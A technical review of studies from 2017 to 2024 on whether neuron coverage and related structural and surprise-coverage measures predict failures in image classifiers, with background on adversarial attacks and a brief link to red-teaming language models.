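# Does neuron coverage predict faults in image classifiers? The studies of 2019 to 2021 and what they imply for red-teaming language models

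## What is neuron coverage, and why was it expected to reveal faults?

Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a neural network. It is the share of the network's neurons that become active on at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Programmers distrust code that no test has run, because the tests could not have revealed a bug there. Pei and colleagues reasoned that inactive neurons should be distrusted for the same reason, and that tests which activate more of a network should expose more of its mistakes. Other researchers have since proposed finer counts of the same kind, and these measures are together called structural coverage.

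Researchers have tested the idea mainly on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture, and for the most part higher coverage does not go with more faults found. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 100 classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They found little connection between coverage and robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps its correct answers when someone perturbs the images. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) reached much the same result with a different method in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the most discouraging results in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Of the 64 correlations they computed between neuron coverage and the rate of wrong answers,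 only 2 were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

Later publications have not reversed this. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluated several of the measures and concluded that many are insensitive to how well a set of tests detects defects. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports no new experiment, but cites the earlier ones and expresses doubt that a better way of counting neurons would be a reliable metric either.

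Whether neuron coverage predicts faults matters for language models because red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model behave harmfully, could use the same kind of measure to guide their search or decide when to stop.

### Neurons, layers and classifiers

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common function, ReLU, keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one neuron's total is 1 and passes on unchanged, while its neighbor's total is −2 and becomes 0, so the neighbor has no influence on the next layer.

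Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It adjusts them over many labeled examples to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones.

In an image classifier, the first layer holds the pixel values and the last layer holds one number per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number. The classifiers in this literature range from LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, to networks such as ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes, falls between MNIST and ImageNet in difficulty.

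### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

A classifier can score very well on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier labels a panda "gibbon" after a change that people cannot notice.

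Finding these changes by chance would take a very long time, so attacks use the gradient. For each pixel, it shows whether the loss would rise or fall, and how quickly, if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

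$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $J$ the loss, and $\epsilon$ the small step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel changes by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. One network in the 2014 experiments misclassified 89.4% of the pictures made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

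Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times to search for the picture with the highest loss within a fixed distance of the original. It starts from a random point close to the original picture. Each step moves a little in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$.

The C&W attack takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which points out that FGSM aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works. C&W does make that attempt. It has no fixed allowance, and puts the size of the change $\delta$ into the quantity to minimize:

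$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + \lambda \cdot L(x + \delta)$$

The first term measures the size of the change. The second is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

All of these are gradient-based attacks, and none of them uses coverage. They cause most of the wrong answers that the studies of coverage count, and they are the obvious alternative to any search that coverage is supposed to guide.

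### Code coverage and the analogy

The simplest form of code coverage is statement coverage, the percentage of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each "if", and path coverage, which is much harder to achieve, counts whole routes through the program. Some industries require certain levels of coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality. Avionics uses a stricter criterion, MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

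Pei and colleagues illustrate the case for code coverage with a program whose bug appears only when the input equals one particular value. Random tests will almost certainly miss the bug, but a tester who looks at the coverage figures will notice a branch that never ran and can write a test that reaches it.

Full coverage does not prove a program correct, since a faulty line can run many times without causing a failure. Yan and colleagues regard the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work that found no such correlation. Larger test sets also tend to cover more code and catch more bugs, whether or not the added coverage helps to find them. Neural-network researchers therefore borrowed a measure that was standard practice but whose value as a guide to software quality was disputed.

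Huang and colleagues describe neuron coverage as the neural-network variant of statement coverage, in which neurons correspond to statements and activating a neuron corresponds to running a statement. Yan and colleagues extend the comparison to the whole development cycle. In ordinary software, a test generator uses coverage measurements to guide its search for new tests, and developers fix the bugs behind the tests that fail. With a neural network, misclassified images are the failing tests, and retraining on them takes the place of fixing bugs.

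Pei and colleagues based their comparison of neurons to program statements on research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect its own feature. Early layers respond to edges and colors, and later ones to things like noses and wheels. Their example is a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". If the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, ordinary testing will probably never reveal the error, because few pictures contain a red nose.

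The example illustrates why neuron coverage was expected to reveal faults, but it fits the measure poorly because the mistake depends on two neurons being active together. Tests with one ordinary face and one red car would cover both neurons without revealing the mistake. Yan and colleagues raise the broader concern that a program statement either runs or does not, while activations vary continuously and may carry meaning only as a whole pattern.

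### How the measures work

Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the test suite (the set of test inputs), and $\phi(x,n)$ the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. Someone has to choose a threshold $t$ above which a neuron counts as active. Neuron coverage (NC) is then

$$\mathrm{NC} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \phi(x,n) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for at least one", and Harel-Canada and colleagues repeat the "for all" version. It must be a slip, because under that version adding a test could never raise coverage, and Pei and colleagues describe their experiments in terms of "at least one input".

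Under NC, a neuron is either covered or not. In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues proposed five criteria that take more of the activation into account. Three of them use the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Values inside this range form the neuron's major function region, and values outside it form the corner-case region.

**k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC)** divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of all sections that some test input has reached:

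$$\mathrm{KMNC} = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{number of sections of } n \text{ reached})}{k \times |N|}$$

**Neuron boundary coverage (NBC)** looks outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test input pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test input pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Each neuron has two outer regions, so

$$\mathrm{NBC} = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2 \times |N|}$$

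**Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC)** counts the upper side only:

$$\mathrm{SNAC} = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

The other two criteria compare neurons within a layer and need no training range. Write $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ for the $k$ most active neurons of layer $i$ on input $x$. **Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC)** is the share of neurons that have ever been among them:

$$\mathrm{TKNC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

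**Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP)** records the full list of top neurons, layer by layer, for each input, and counts how many different lists the test suite produces. With $l$ layers,

$$\mathrm{TKNP} = \left|\{(\mathrm{top}_k(x,1), \ldots, \mathrm{top}_k(x,l)) : x \in T\}\right|$$

TKNP is a count rather than a percentage, and it is the closest of these measures to path coverage in software.

A small example shows how much the answer depends on the criterion. Suppose a network has one layer of four neurons whose activations each ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and the test suite has two inputs.

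| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Input B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, input A activates neuron 1 and input B activates neuron 2, so NC is 50%. At a threshold of 0.25, neuron 4 counts as well and NC is 75%. With each neuron's training range split into four sections, neurons 1 and 2 each reach two sections and neurons 3 and 4 reach one each, so KMNC is 6 out of 16. The most active neuron is neuron 1 on input A and neuron 2 on input B, so top-1 TKNC is 2 out of 4 and TKNP is 2. No activation leaves the training range, so NBC and SNAC are both 0.

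Suppose the test set gains an input C, with activations of 0.2, 0.1, 1.3 and 0.3. Neuron 3 is now above its training range, so SNAC rises to 1 out of 4 and NBC to 1 out of 8. KMNC does not change, because C reaches no new section inside any neuron's range. NC at a threshold of 0.5 rises to 75%.

When Pei and colleagues compared layers whose outputs differ in scale, they first rescaled each layer's activations, separately for each input, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. In the table above, this rescaling changes neuron 4's activation on input B from 0.4 to 0.67, which raises NC at a threshold of 0.5 from 50% to 75% with no change in the tests. Ma and colleagues object to this rescaling because the same rescaled value means different things on different inputs. They also object to using a single threshold for all neurons, since some neurons' activations vary widely and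 others' hardly at all.

### DeepXplore: searching for disagreement and coverage together

*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as part of a system for generating tests, also called DeepXplore. Such a system needs a way to detect wrong answers without human labels for every new image. DeepXplore does this by comparing several networks trained for the same task. If two of them classify an image as a car and the third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong. The system misses any mistake that all the networks share.

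The search begins with an ordinary image, the seed, on which all the networks agree. Call their shared answer $c$. The system picks one network $j$ at random, along with a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated, and then changes the image step by step so as to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. The first term keeps the other networks predicting the original class, the second pushes network $j$ away from it, and the third tries to activate the inactive neuron. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. Each step follows the gradient of the whole expression, as in an adversarial attack, but the permitted changes are visible. DeepXplore can lighten or darken the whole image, cover part of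 it with a rectangle, or scatter small black patches over it to imitate dirt on a lens. When the networks disagree, the system saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons, and moves on to the next seed.

This method was very good at finding disagreements. Pei and colleagues tried it on 15 networks and five datasets, two of which contained software and documents instead of images. From 2,000 seeds per network, they found 1,969 to 1,996 disagreements for each of three ImageNet classifiers. In one driving example, a network correctly steered left for the original picture but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

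There is less evidence about how much neuron coverage contributed to this. Pei and colleagues first compared neuron coverage with code coverage. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the Python code behind every network, but neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 never exceeded 34%, and it was 1.5% or less for the ImageNet classifiers. This shows convincingly that code coverage is useless for neural networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is useful.

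Next they tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. Neuron coverage therefore responds at least to variety in the classes present. This result doesn't show whether it also responds to the much finer differences between a correct and an incorrect answer.

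DeepXplore also reported that its tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen test images and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial images. But its search aimed to increase coverage, so this result should be expected and is little evidence that coverage reveals faults.

The most informative experiment compared runs of DeepXplore on MNIST with the coverage term switched off ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and on ($\lambda_2 = 1$). It made this comparison three times, using 2,000 seeds each time.

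| Run | Average distance from seed image, off → on | NC at threshold 0.25, off → on | Disagreements found, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

With the coverage term on, NC rose by a little over one percentage point, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues still count this as a success because they think the term steers the search toward more diverse mistakes. They use the first column of results as the measure of diversity.

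That column is weaker support than it looks. It adds up how much the pixels of each generated image differ from those of the seed image. Images that all differ greatly from the seed in the same way would score well, but they could all reveal the same weakness.

In a second set of runs, Pei and colleagues raised the coverage weight from 0.5 to 3, and the time to the first disagreement increased on all five datasets, for instance from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds on MNIST. Even the earliest data therefore suggested that pursuing coverage means finding fewer mistakes. It was unclear whether coverage had some other benefit that would make up for this.

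### DeepGauge: adversarial examples raise coverage

Ma and colleagues took images already known to cause mistakes and checked whether adding them to a test suite raises coverage. For MNIST, they started with the 10,000 standard test images and three LeNet classifiers. They generated 10,000 adversarial images at a time with one of four attacks, added them to the standard images, and measured coverage on the combined suite of 20,000. The attacks were FGSM, C&W, the basic iterative method (BIM) and JSMA. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and JSMA alters only the few pixels that most influence the answer.

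Coverage generally went up. These are the figures for one of the classifiers, LeNet-4, with the JSMA images added:

| Criterion | Original test images | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| KMNC (10,000 sections) | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| TKNC (top 1) | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| TKNP (top 1) | 787 | 1,395 |

Ma and colleagues also used a sample of 5,000 ImageNet test images, where coverage of the outer regions rose most in relative terms. Adding BIM images raised ResNet-50's NBC from 4.1% to 11.5% and its SNAC from 4.7% to 13.1%. Adding C&W images had much less effect on these two criteria, perhaps because the attack changes each image so little.

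Plain neuron coverage was almost the same with and without the adversarial images on both datasets, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. This was Ma and colleagues' main argument for finer criteria, since a measure that does not distinguish correctly classified images from misclassified ones is unlikely to help anyone find errors.

They concluded that higher coverage on their criteria potentially indicates a higher chance of detecting defects. But they noted that more coverage does not necessarily mean finding new defects, in neural networks or in ordinary software.

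### Failures and faults

"Defect" is ambiguous in this literature. In software engineering, a failure is a wrong result on a particular input, and a fault is the error in the code that causes it. One fault can cause any number of failures. Testers count failing tests because they can see them, but they want to find and repair the faults.

The same distinction applies to a classifier, but it is harder to draw because a fault in a neural network can't be traced to a line of code. Suppose a driving network steers badly whenever the scene is dark. A hundred darkened pictures will produce a hundred failures that arguably come from a single fault. Pei and colleagues warned that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality for images, because anyone can produce more of them by making tiny changes to an image that already causes one.

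Most later studies still count failures. Ma and colleagues treat misclassified adversarial images as revealing defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues equate the defect detection rate with the attack success rate, which is the share of altered images that the classifier gets wrong. This is understandable, since there is no agreed way to list the faults of a neural network. But testing guided by a coverage measure could in principle reveal more faults while producing fewer failures. Pei and colleagues believed this had happened in their MNIST runs, but they did not count root causes, so their experiment cannot confirm it.

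### Rank correlation

The studies test whether coverage is associated with failures or robustness by computing correlations, mostly rank correlations. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, not their size. It ranges from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no consistent tendency, to 1, where the two always rise together.

Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both report Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of cases. Suppose three test suites have coverage of 50%, 60% and 70% and find 4, 9 and 7 failures. Coverage and failures both rise from the first suite to the second and from the first to the third. From the second to the third, coverage rises but failures fall. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Spearman's rho, another common rank correlation, compares the ranks themselves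 and gives 0.5 for the same data. The two coefficients usually have the same sign, but their values are not interchangeable.

Dong and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, because their data showed no linear trend and tau does not require one. They found the same overall pattern when they repeated the analysis with Spearman's coefficient and with the ordinary linear correlation coefficient.

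The studies also differ in what they compare. Dong and colleagues compare different classifiers on the same test images, Yan and colleagues retrain a classifier on training sets with increasing coverage, and Harel-Canada and colleagues compare 2,095 test suites. Only the comparison of test suites directly tests whether tests with higher coverage find more failures.

The studies also use different scales for the strength of a correlation. Dong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues call a coefficient below 0.4 low, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, and anything higher high or very high. Harel-Canada and colleagues call values up to 0.3 weak, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, and anything higher strong. Both scales ignore the sign. A coefficient of 0.35 is therefore low in two of the studies and moderate in the third. Dong and colleagues, like Harel-Canada and colleagues, also disregard any correlation with a p-value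 above 0.05, which means that if the two quantities were unrelated, a coefficient at least that far from zero would occur more than one time in twenty.

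## Does higher coverage go with more failures when test suites are the same size?

Adding an input to a test suite can raise its coverage and its number of failures, but can't lower either. Large suites therefore tend to have both higher coverage and more failures than small ones. If a classifier gets 2% of images wrong, a random suite of 100 images will contain about 2 failures and a random suite of 1,000 about 20, and the larger suite will almost certainly activate more neurons too. Across suites of mixed sizes, coverage and the number of failures would be positively correlated even if coverage were unrelated to which images the classifier gets wrong.

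The DeepGauge experiment does not control for suite size, since Ma and colleagues compared 10,000 ordinary MNIST images with a suite of 20,000 that also contained adversarial ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked how much coverage rises from the extra images alone. They measured KMNC for ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, on 5,000 test images, then added either the dataset's other 5,000 test images or 5,000 adversarial images made with C&W. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the check with LeNet-5 on MNIST in a revised version of the study, *Revisiting deep neural network test coverage from the test effectiveness perspective*.

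| Test suite | KMNC, ResNet-20 | KMNC, LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 natural images | 58.53% | 61.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more natural images | 64.50% | 68.77% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% | 65.87% |

"Natural" here means unaltered images from the dataset. Both times, these images raised coverage more than the adversarial images did, so a rise in KMNC after adding adversarial images is not evidence that KMNC responds to failures. But the check covers only one criterion and one attack. It leaves out NBC and SNAC, which showed the largest relative rises in Ma and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

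### The same problem in ordinary software

Software engineers had already argued about test suite size. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From each program's existing tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on), 31,000 in all. To measure how well a suite finds faults, they used a tool to make thousands of copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and calculated the share that the suite detected.

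Ignoring suite size, coverage correlated strongly with the share of errors detected, with a Kendall's tau between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program. Comparing only suites of the same size always lowered the correlation, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size.

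Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of errors a suite detects in the code it runs. This separates how thoroughly a suite checks the code from how much code it reaches. Among suites of the same size, this share generally had a low correlation with coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. They concluded that low coverage can point to untested code, but high coverage is a poor target because it does not show that the tests are effective.

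Six years later Holmes joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in arguing, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, that researchers should not hold suite size fixed. (This is not the Chen who led the neural-network study.) They say that developers do not set out to write exactly 100 tests, and that neither developers nor test-generation tools pick tests at random from a pool. They add that size and coverage are so closely related in practice that holding one fixed inevitably weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. They cite a 2014 study by Gopinath and others of 250 Java projects, which used the projects' existing test suites. In that study, statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of deliberately inserted errors, and knowing the size of the suite did not improve the prediction.

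Their statistical objection concerns studies of single faults, where each suite either detects the fault or does not. A correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed quantity such as coverage cannot reach 1. If a suite detects the fault with probability $p$, the highest possible value is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}z_{1-p}^2\right)$$

where $z_{1-p}$ is the point that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $1-p$. The maximum is about 0.8 when $p$ is 0.5, and only 0.58 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. In one example, 23 of a program's 6,068 tests reveal a certain bug. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests finds the bug 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure could not reach a correlation above 0.56. This limit matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes's own results, because they measured the share of thousands of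 errors that each suite detected.

The objections are also weaker for image classifiers. One image is a well-defined test, it costs about as much to label as any other, and testers often do draw images at random from a pool. The ceiling of 0.8 applies to yes-or-no results, not to the share of images that a classifier gets wrong. Holding size fixed is also useful in practice, because it shows whether someone who can afford to label 1,000 images should prefer the 1,000 with the higher coverage. But we can learn little from random suites about suites deliberately generated to raise coverage, which need their own experiments.

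### Mixing natural and adversarial inputs

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues applied the fixed-size method to neural networks. They used nine pairs of a dataset and a network:

- LeNet-5 on MNIST
- VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10
- ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten
- VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet
- two driving networks, Dave and Chauffeur, which output a number instead of a class
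- DeepSpeech, which recognizes spoken words

For each pair, they generated as many adversarial inputs as there were test inputs. They used FGSM, C&W, BIM and JSMA for the six image classifiers. For the driving networks they blocked parts of the picture or changed its lighting, and for speech they used an attack designed for audio. They then built 500 suites for each combination of pair, attack and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), mixing natural and adversarial inputs in a random ratio for each suite. They calculated Spearman's rho between the suites' coverage and their share of adversarial inputs.

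Test suite size made little difference to the results, so the published figures are for suites of 1,000 inputs. These include 29 combinations of network and attack. The table counts those with at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more).

| Criterion | Combinations at 0.4 or above | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0 of 29 | −0.86 | 0.34 |
| TKNC | 2 of 29 | −0.98 | 0.53 |
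| KMNC | 1 of 29 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| NBC | 3 of 29 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| SNAC | 5 of 29 | −0.65 | 0.81 |

Plain neuron coverage never had a moderate positive correlation. KMNC had one in a single combination (3.45%) and a significant negative correlation in 13 (44.83%), where suites with more adversarial inputs tended to cover less of the network. SNAC had a moderate positive correlation most often, in five combinations (17.24%), but had no significant correlation in 12 others.

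SNAC's stronger correlation with failures also depended on the attack. For ResNet-20, it was 0.72 with FGSM images and 0.14 with C&W images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's larger changes, which more easily push neurons above their training range. Some of the altered pictures may be too distorted to be relevant to the task. If so, a high correlation shows that SNAC detects distorted pictures, which is less useful than detecting pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

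An adversarial input does not always fool the network, and natural inputs sometimes do. The team therefore repeated the analysis using the share of inputs that each network misclassified instead of the share that were adversarial. For most combinations the correlations barely changed, since the two shares rise and fall together. ResNet-50 under C&W was an exception. Its KMNC correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.66, while its TKNC correlation fell from −0.71 to −0.90. Suites with more failures therefore tended to score higher on KMNC but lower on TKNC, although both criteria are meant to measure how thoroughly a suite exercises the network.

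A smaller experiment tested Sign-Sign Coverage, which adapts the avionics criterion MC/DC to neural networks. It counts the pairs of neurons in neighboring layers where the tests show that a sign change in one independently changes the sign of the other. It takes far longer to compute than the other criteria, so the team tried it only on VGG-16 with C&W images. Across 200 suites of 1,000 inputs each, its correlation with the share of adversarial inputs was −0.54.

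### Surprise coverage

Chen and colleagues also tested surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019. It scores each input by how unusual its activations are compared with those of the training data, then measures how wide a range of scores the test suite spans, rather than counting neurons.

There are two ways to calculate the score, and both start from $a(x)$, the list of activations that input $x$ produces in one chosen layer. Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) takes the training inputs whose label matches the network's prediction for $x$ and estimates how densely their activations are packed around $a(x)$. If $\hat{f}$ is this estimated density, then

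$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat{f}(a(x))$$

so an input in a sparsely populated region gets a high score. Distance-based surprise (DSA) uses the nearest training input of the predicted class, $x_a$, and the training input from any other class that is nearest to $x_a$, called $x_b$:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a) - a(x_b)\|}$$

A high DSA means that the input is far from its supposed class, relative to the gap between that class and its nearest neighbor.

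To turn scores into coverage, the tester chooses a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ and divides the range between them into $n$ equal sections. Coverage is the share of sections that contain at least one input's score. This measure is called LSC when the scores are LSA and DSC when they are DSA. The upper bound is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign classifier.

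LSC did much better than any count of neurons. It had moderate or stronger positive correlations with the adversarial share for five of the nine pairs: LeNet-5, ResNet-20, both driving networks and DeepSpeech. On MNIST its correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for every attack. But it did poorly on the harder image datasets, with negative correlations for CIFAR-100 and none above 0.19 for the two ImageNet classifiers. DSC did well for only two pairs, and its correlation for CIFAR-100 was around −0.7. Both scores depend on the class the network predicts, and Chen and colleagues suspect the scores become unreliable when a network makes many mistakes.

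The choice of $U$ is a more serious weakness. The team had followed the advice of the measure's inventors and set it to the highest score of any test input, so it excluded nothing. When they lowered it to leave out the top 10% of scores, LSC's correlation on MNIST with FGSM images fell from 0.91 to 0.08, and for ResNet-20 it fell from 0.71 to −0.86.

For example, suppose natural images all score between 0 and 20, adversarial images score anywhere from 20 to 100, and $U$ is 100. Natural images can then fill only a fifth of the range, while each additional adversarial image has a good chance of reaching a new section. If $U$ drops to 20, adversarial images add no coverage, so a suite with more of them tends to cover less because it has fewer natural images. LSC's success therefore seems to come mainly from the most extreme inputs, which the upper bound is meant to exclude. No one had a rule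 for choosing $U$, so a tester could not have known in advance whether high LSC was a good or bad sign.

### The revised study and the role of classes

The revision studied ten pairs, all with suites of 800 inputs. It added a text classifier, the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST and another structural criterion, importance-driven coverage, and dropped ImageNet. The share of failures in a suite ranged from 0 to 70%, and every suite for a classifier contained all the classes. Yan, Chen and colleagues describe their conclusions as relatively positive, in contrast to all earlier studies.

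Structural coverage again did badly in the basic comparison, so the positive part does not come from there. NC's correlation with the share of failures exceeded 0.4 in only 2 of 30 combinations, both involving driving networks. Even for those networks, the correlation was erratic. For one version of Dave, it was 0.65 when the test pictures had blocked patches and −0.76 when they had altered lighting. For another version, it was 0.80 with altered lighting.

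The correlation for LSC now exceeded 0.4 in 27 of the 30 combinations. Part of this improvement must be due to the absence of ImageNet, where LSC had failed before. The upper bound remained a problem, since the correlation for ResNet-20 fell steadily as the team lowered the bound.

For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the correlation between KMNC and the share of failures was positive in the original study but negative in the revision. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.58 in the original, depending on the attack, and from −0.85 to −0.97 in the revision. Both versions used the same network design, dataset and attacks. For the revision, the team used different suites and replaced its own KMNC code with an improved version of Ma and colleagues' code, but the revision does not identify which change reversed the sign. Whichever change was responsible, a single KMNC correlation on MNIST is weak evidence of either a positive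 or a negative relationship.

Yan, Chen and colleagues got a new and more encouraging result when they varied how many of the dataset's classes each suite contained, keeping the size of the suites and the share of failures fixed. NC rose consistently with the number of classes, with correlations from 0.65 to 1.00 across six image classifiers. These correlations somewhat overstate the relationship because each comes from only ten points, the median coverage at each number of classes. LSC showed no such tendency. The NC result fits Pei and colleagues' early finding that images of two different digits share fewer active neurons than two images of the same digit.

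Next, the team built suites from only a tenth of the classes, which for MNIST means a single digit. In these suites, NC correlated with the share of failures at 0.38 to 0.96. The same six classifiers had produced correlations between −0.64 and 0.40 when the suites contained every class. This is probably because a misclassified image activates some of the same neurons as images of another class. In a suite made up entirely of sevens, a seven that the network misclassifies as a one activates neurons that the other sevens leave inactive. If the suite already contains many ones, they have already activated those neurons, so the same mistake adds nothing to coverage.

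This is the best evidence in either version that NC can respond to failures, but its practical value is limited. A tester who knows that every image in a suite is a seven can find the failures by looking for any other predicted label, without measuring coverage. The team suggests instead using coverage to guide the generation of new images from seeds that belong to only a few classes.

### Suites made only of natural inputs

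Most of these results rely on adversarial examples, which may be the wrong test. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) warns that judging coverage by its response to adversarial examples, as most studies still do, can overlook failures on ordinary or borderline inputs that no attack would generate.

Li, Ma and colleagues raised this concern in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), before any of the large correlation studies. They argued that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behavior, while the available natural images are very sparse. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find many failures in any region. In their view, the earlier successes of high-coverage testing probably came from this adversarial search rather than from coverage. The results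 for DeepXplore, which found more disagreements with its coverage term switched off, support this view.

Li and colleagues also compared suites of natural images. According to *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), the suites were the same size but had different misclassification rates, and the existing coverage criteria did not distinguish between them. This design suits the question better than mixing in adversarial images, because it varies the failure rate without changing the kind of image. But it was a preliminary experiment on two datasets. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports the same negative result, along with Li and colleagues' suggestion that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural failures. The group repeated its doubts later in 2019, in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*.

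*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims that its results clearly falsify Li and colleagues' experiments. But it measures coverage of combinations of values in the input data, which it argues amounts to studying the network's input layer. Even if that is true, the results don't show whether coverage of neurons in later layers is related to failures, which is what Li and colleagues had doubted.

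Chen and colleagues also tested random suites of 1,000 natural inputs, with no adversarial examples. They correlated seven coverage measures with the share of failures on nine networks, leaving out two combinations where DSC does not apply. Of the 61 correlations, 45 (73.77%) were not significant, 13 were positive but weak, and 3 were negative. The highest was 0.20. LSC's correlation had reached 0.91 on MNIST when the suites included adversarial images, but reached only 0.12 without them.

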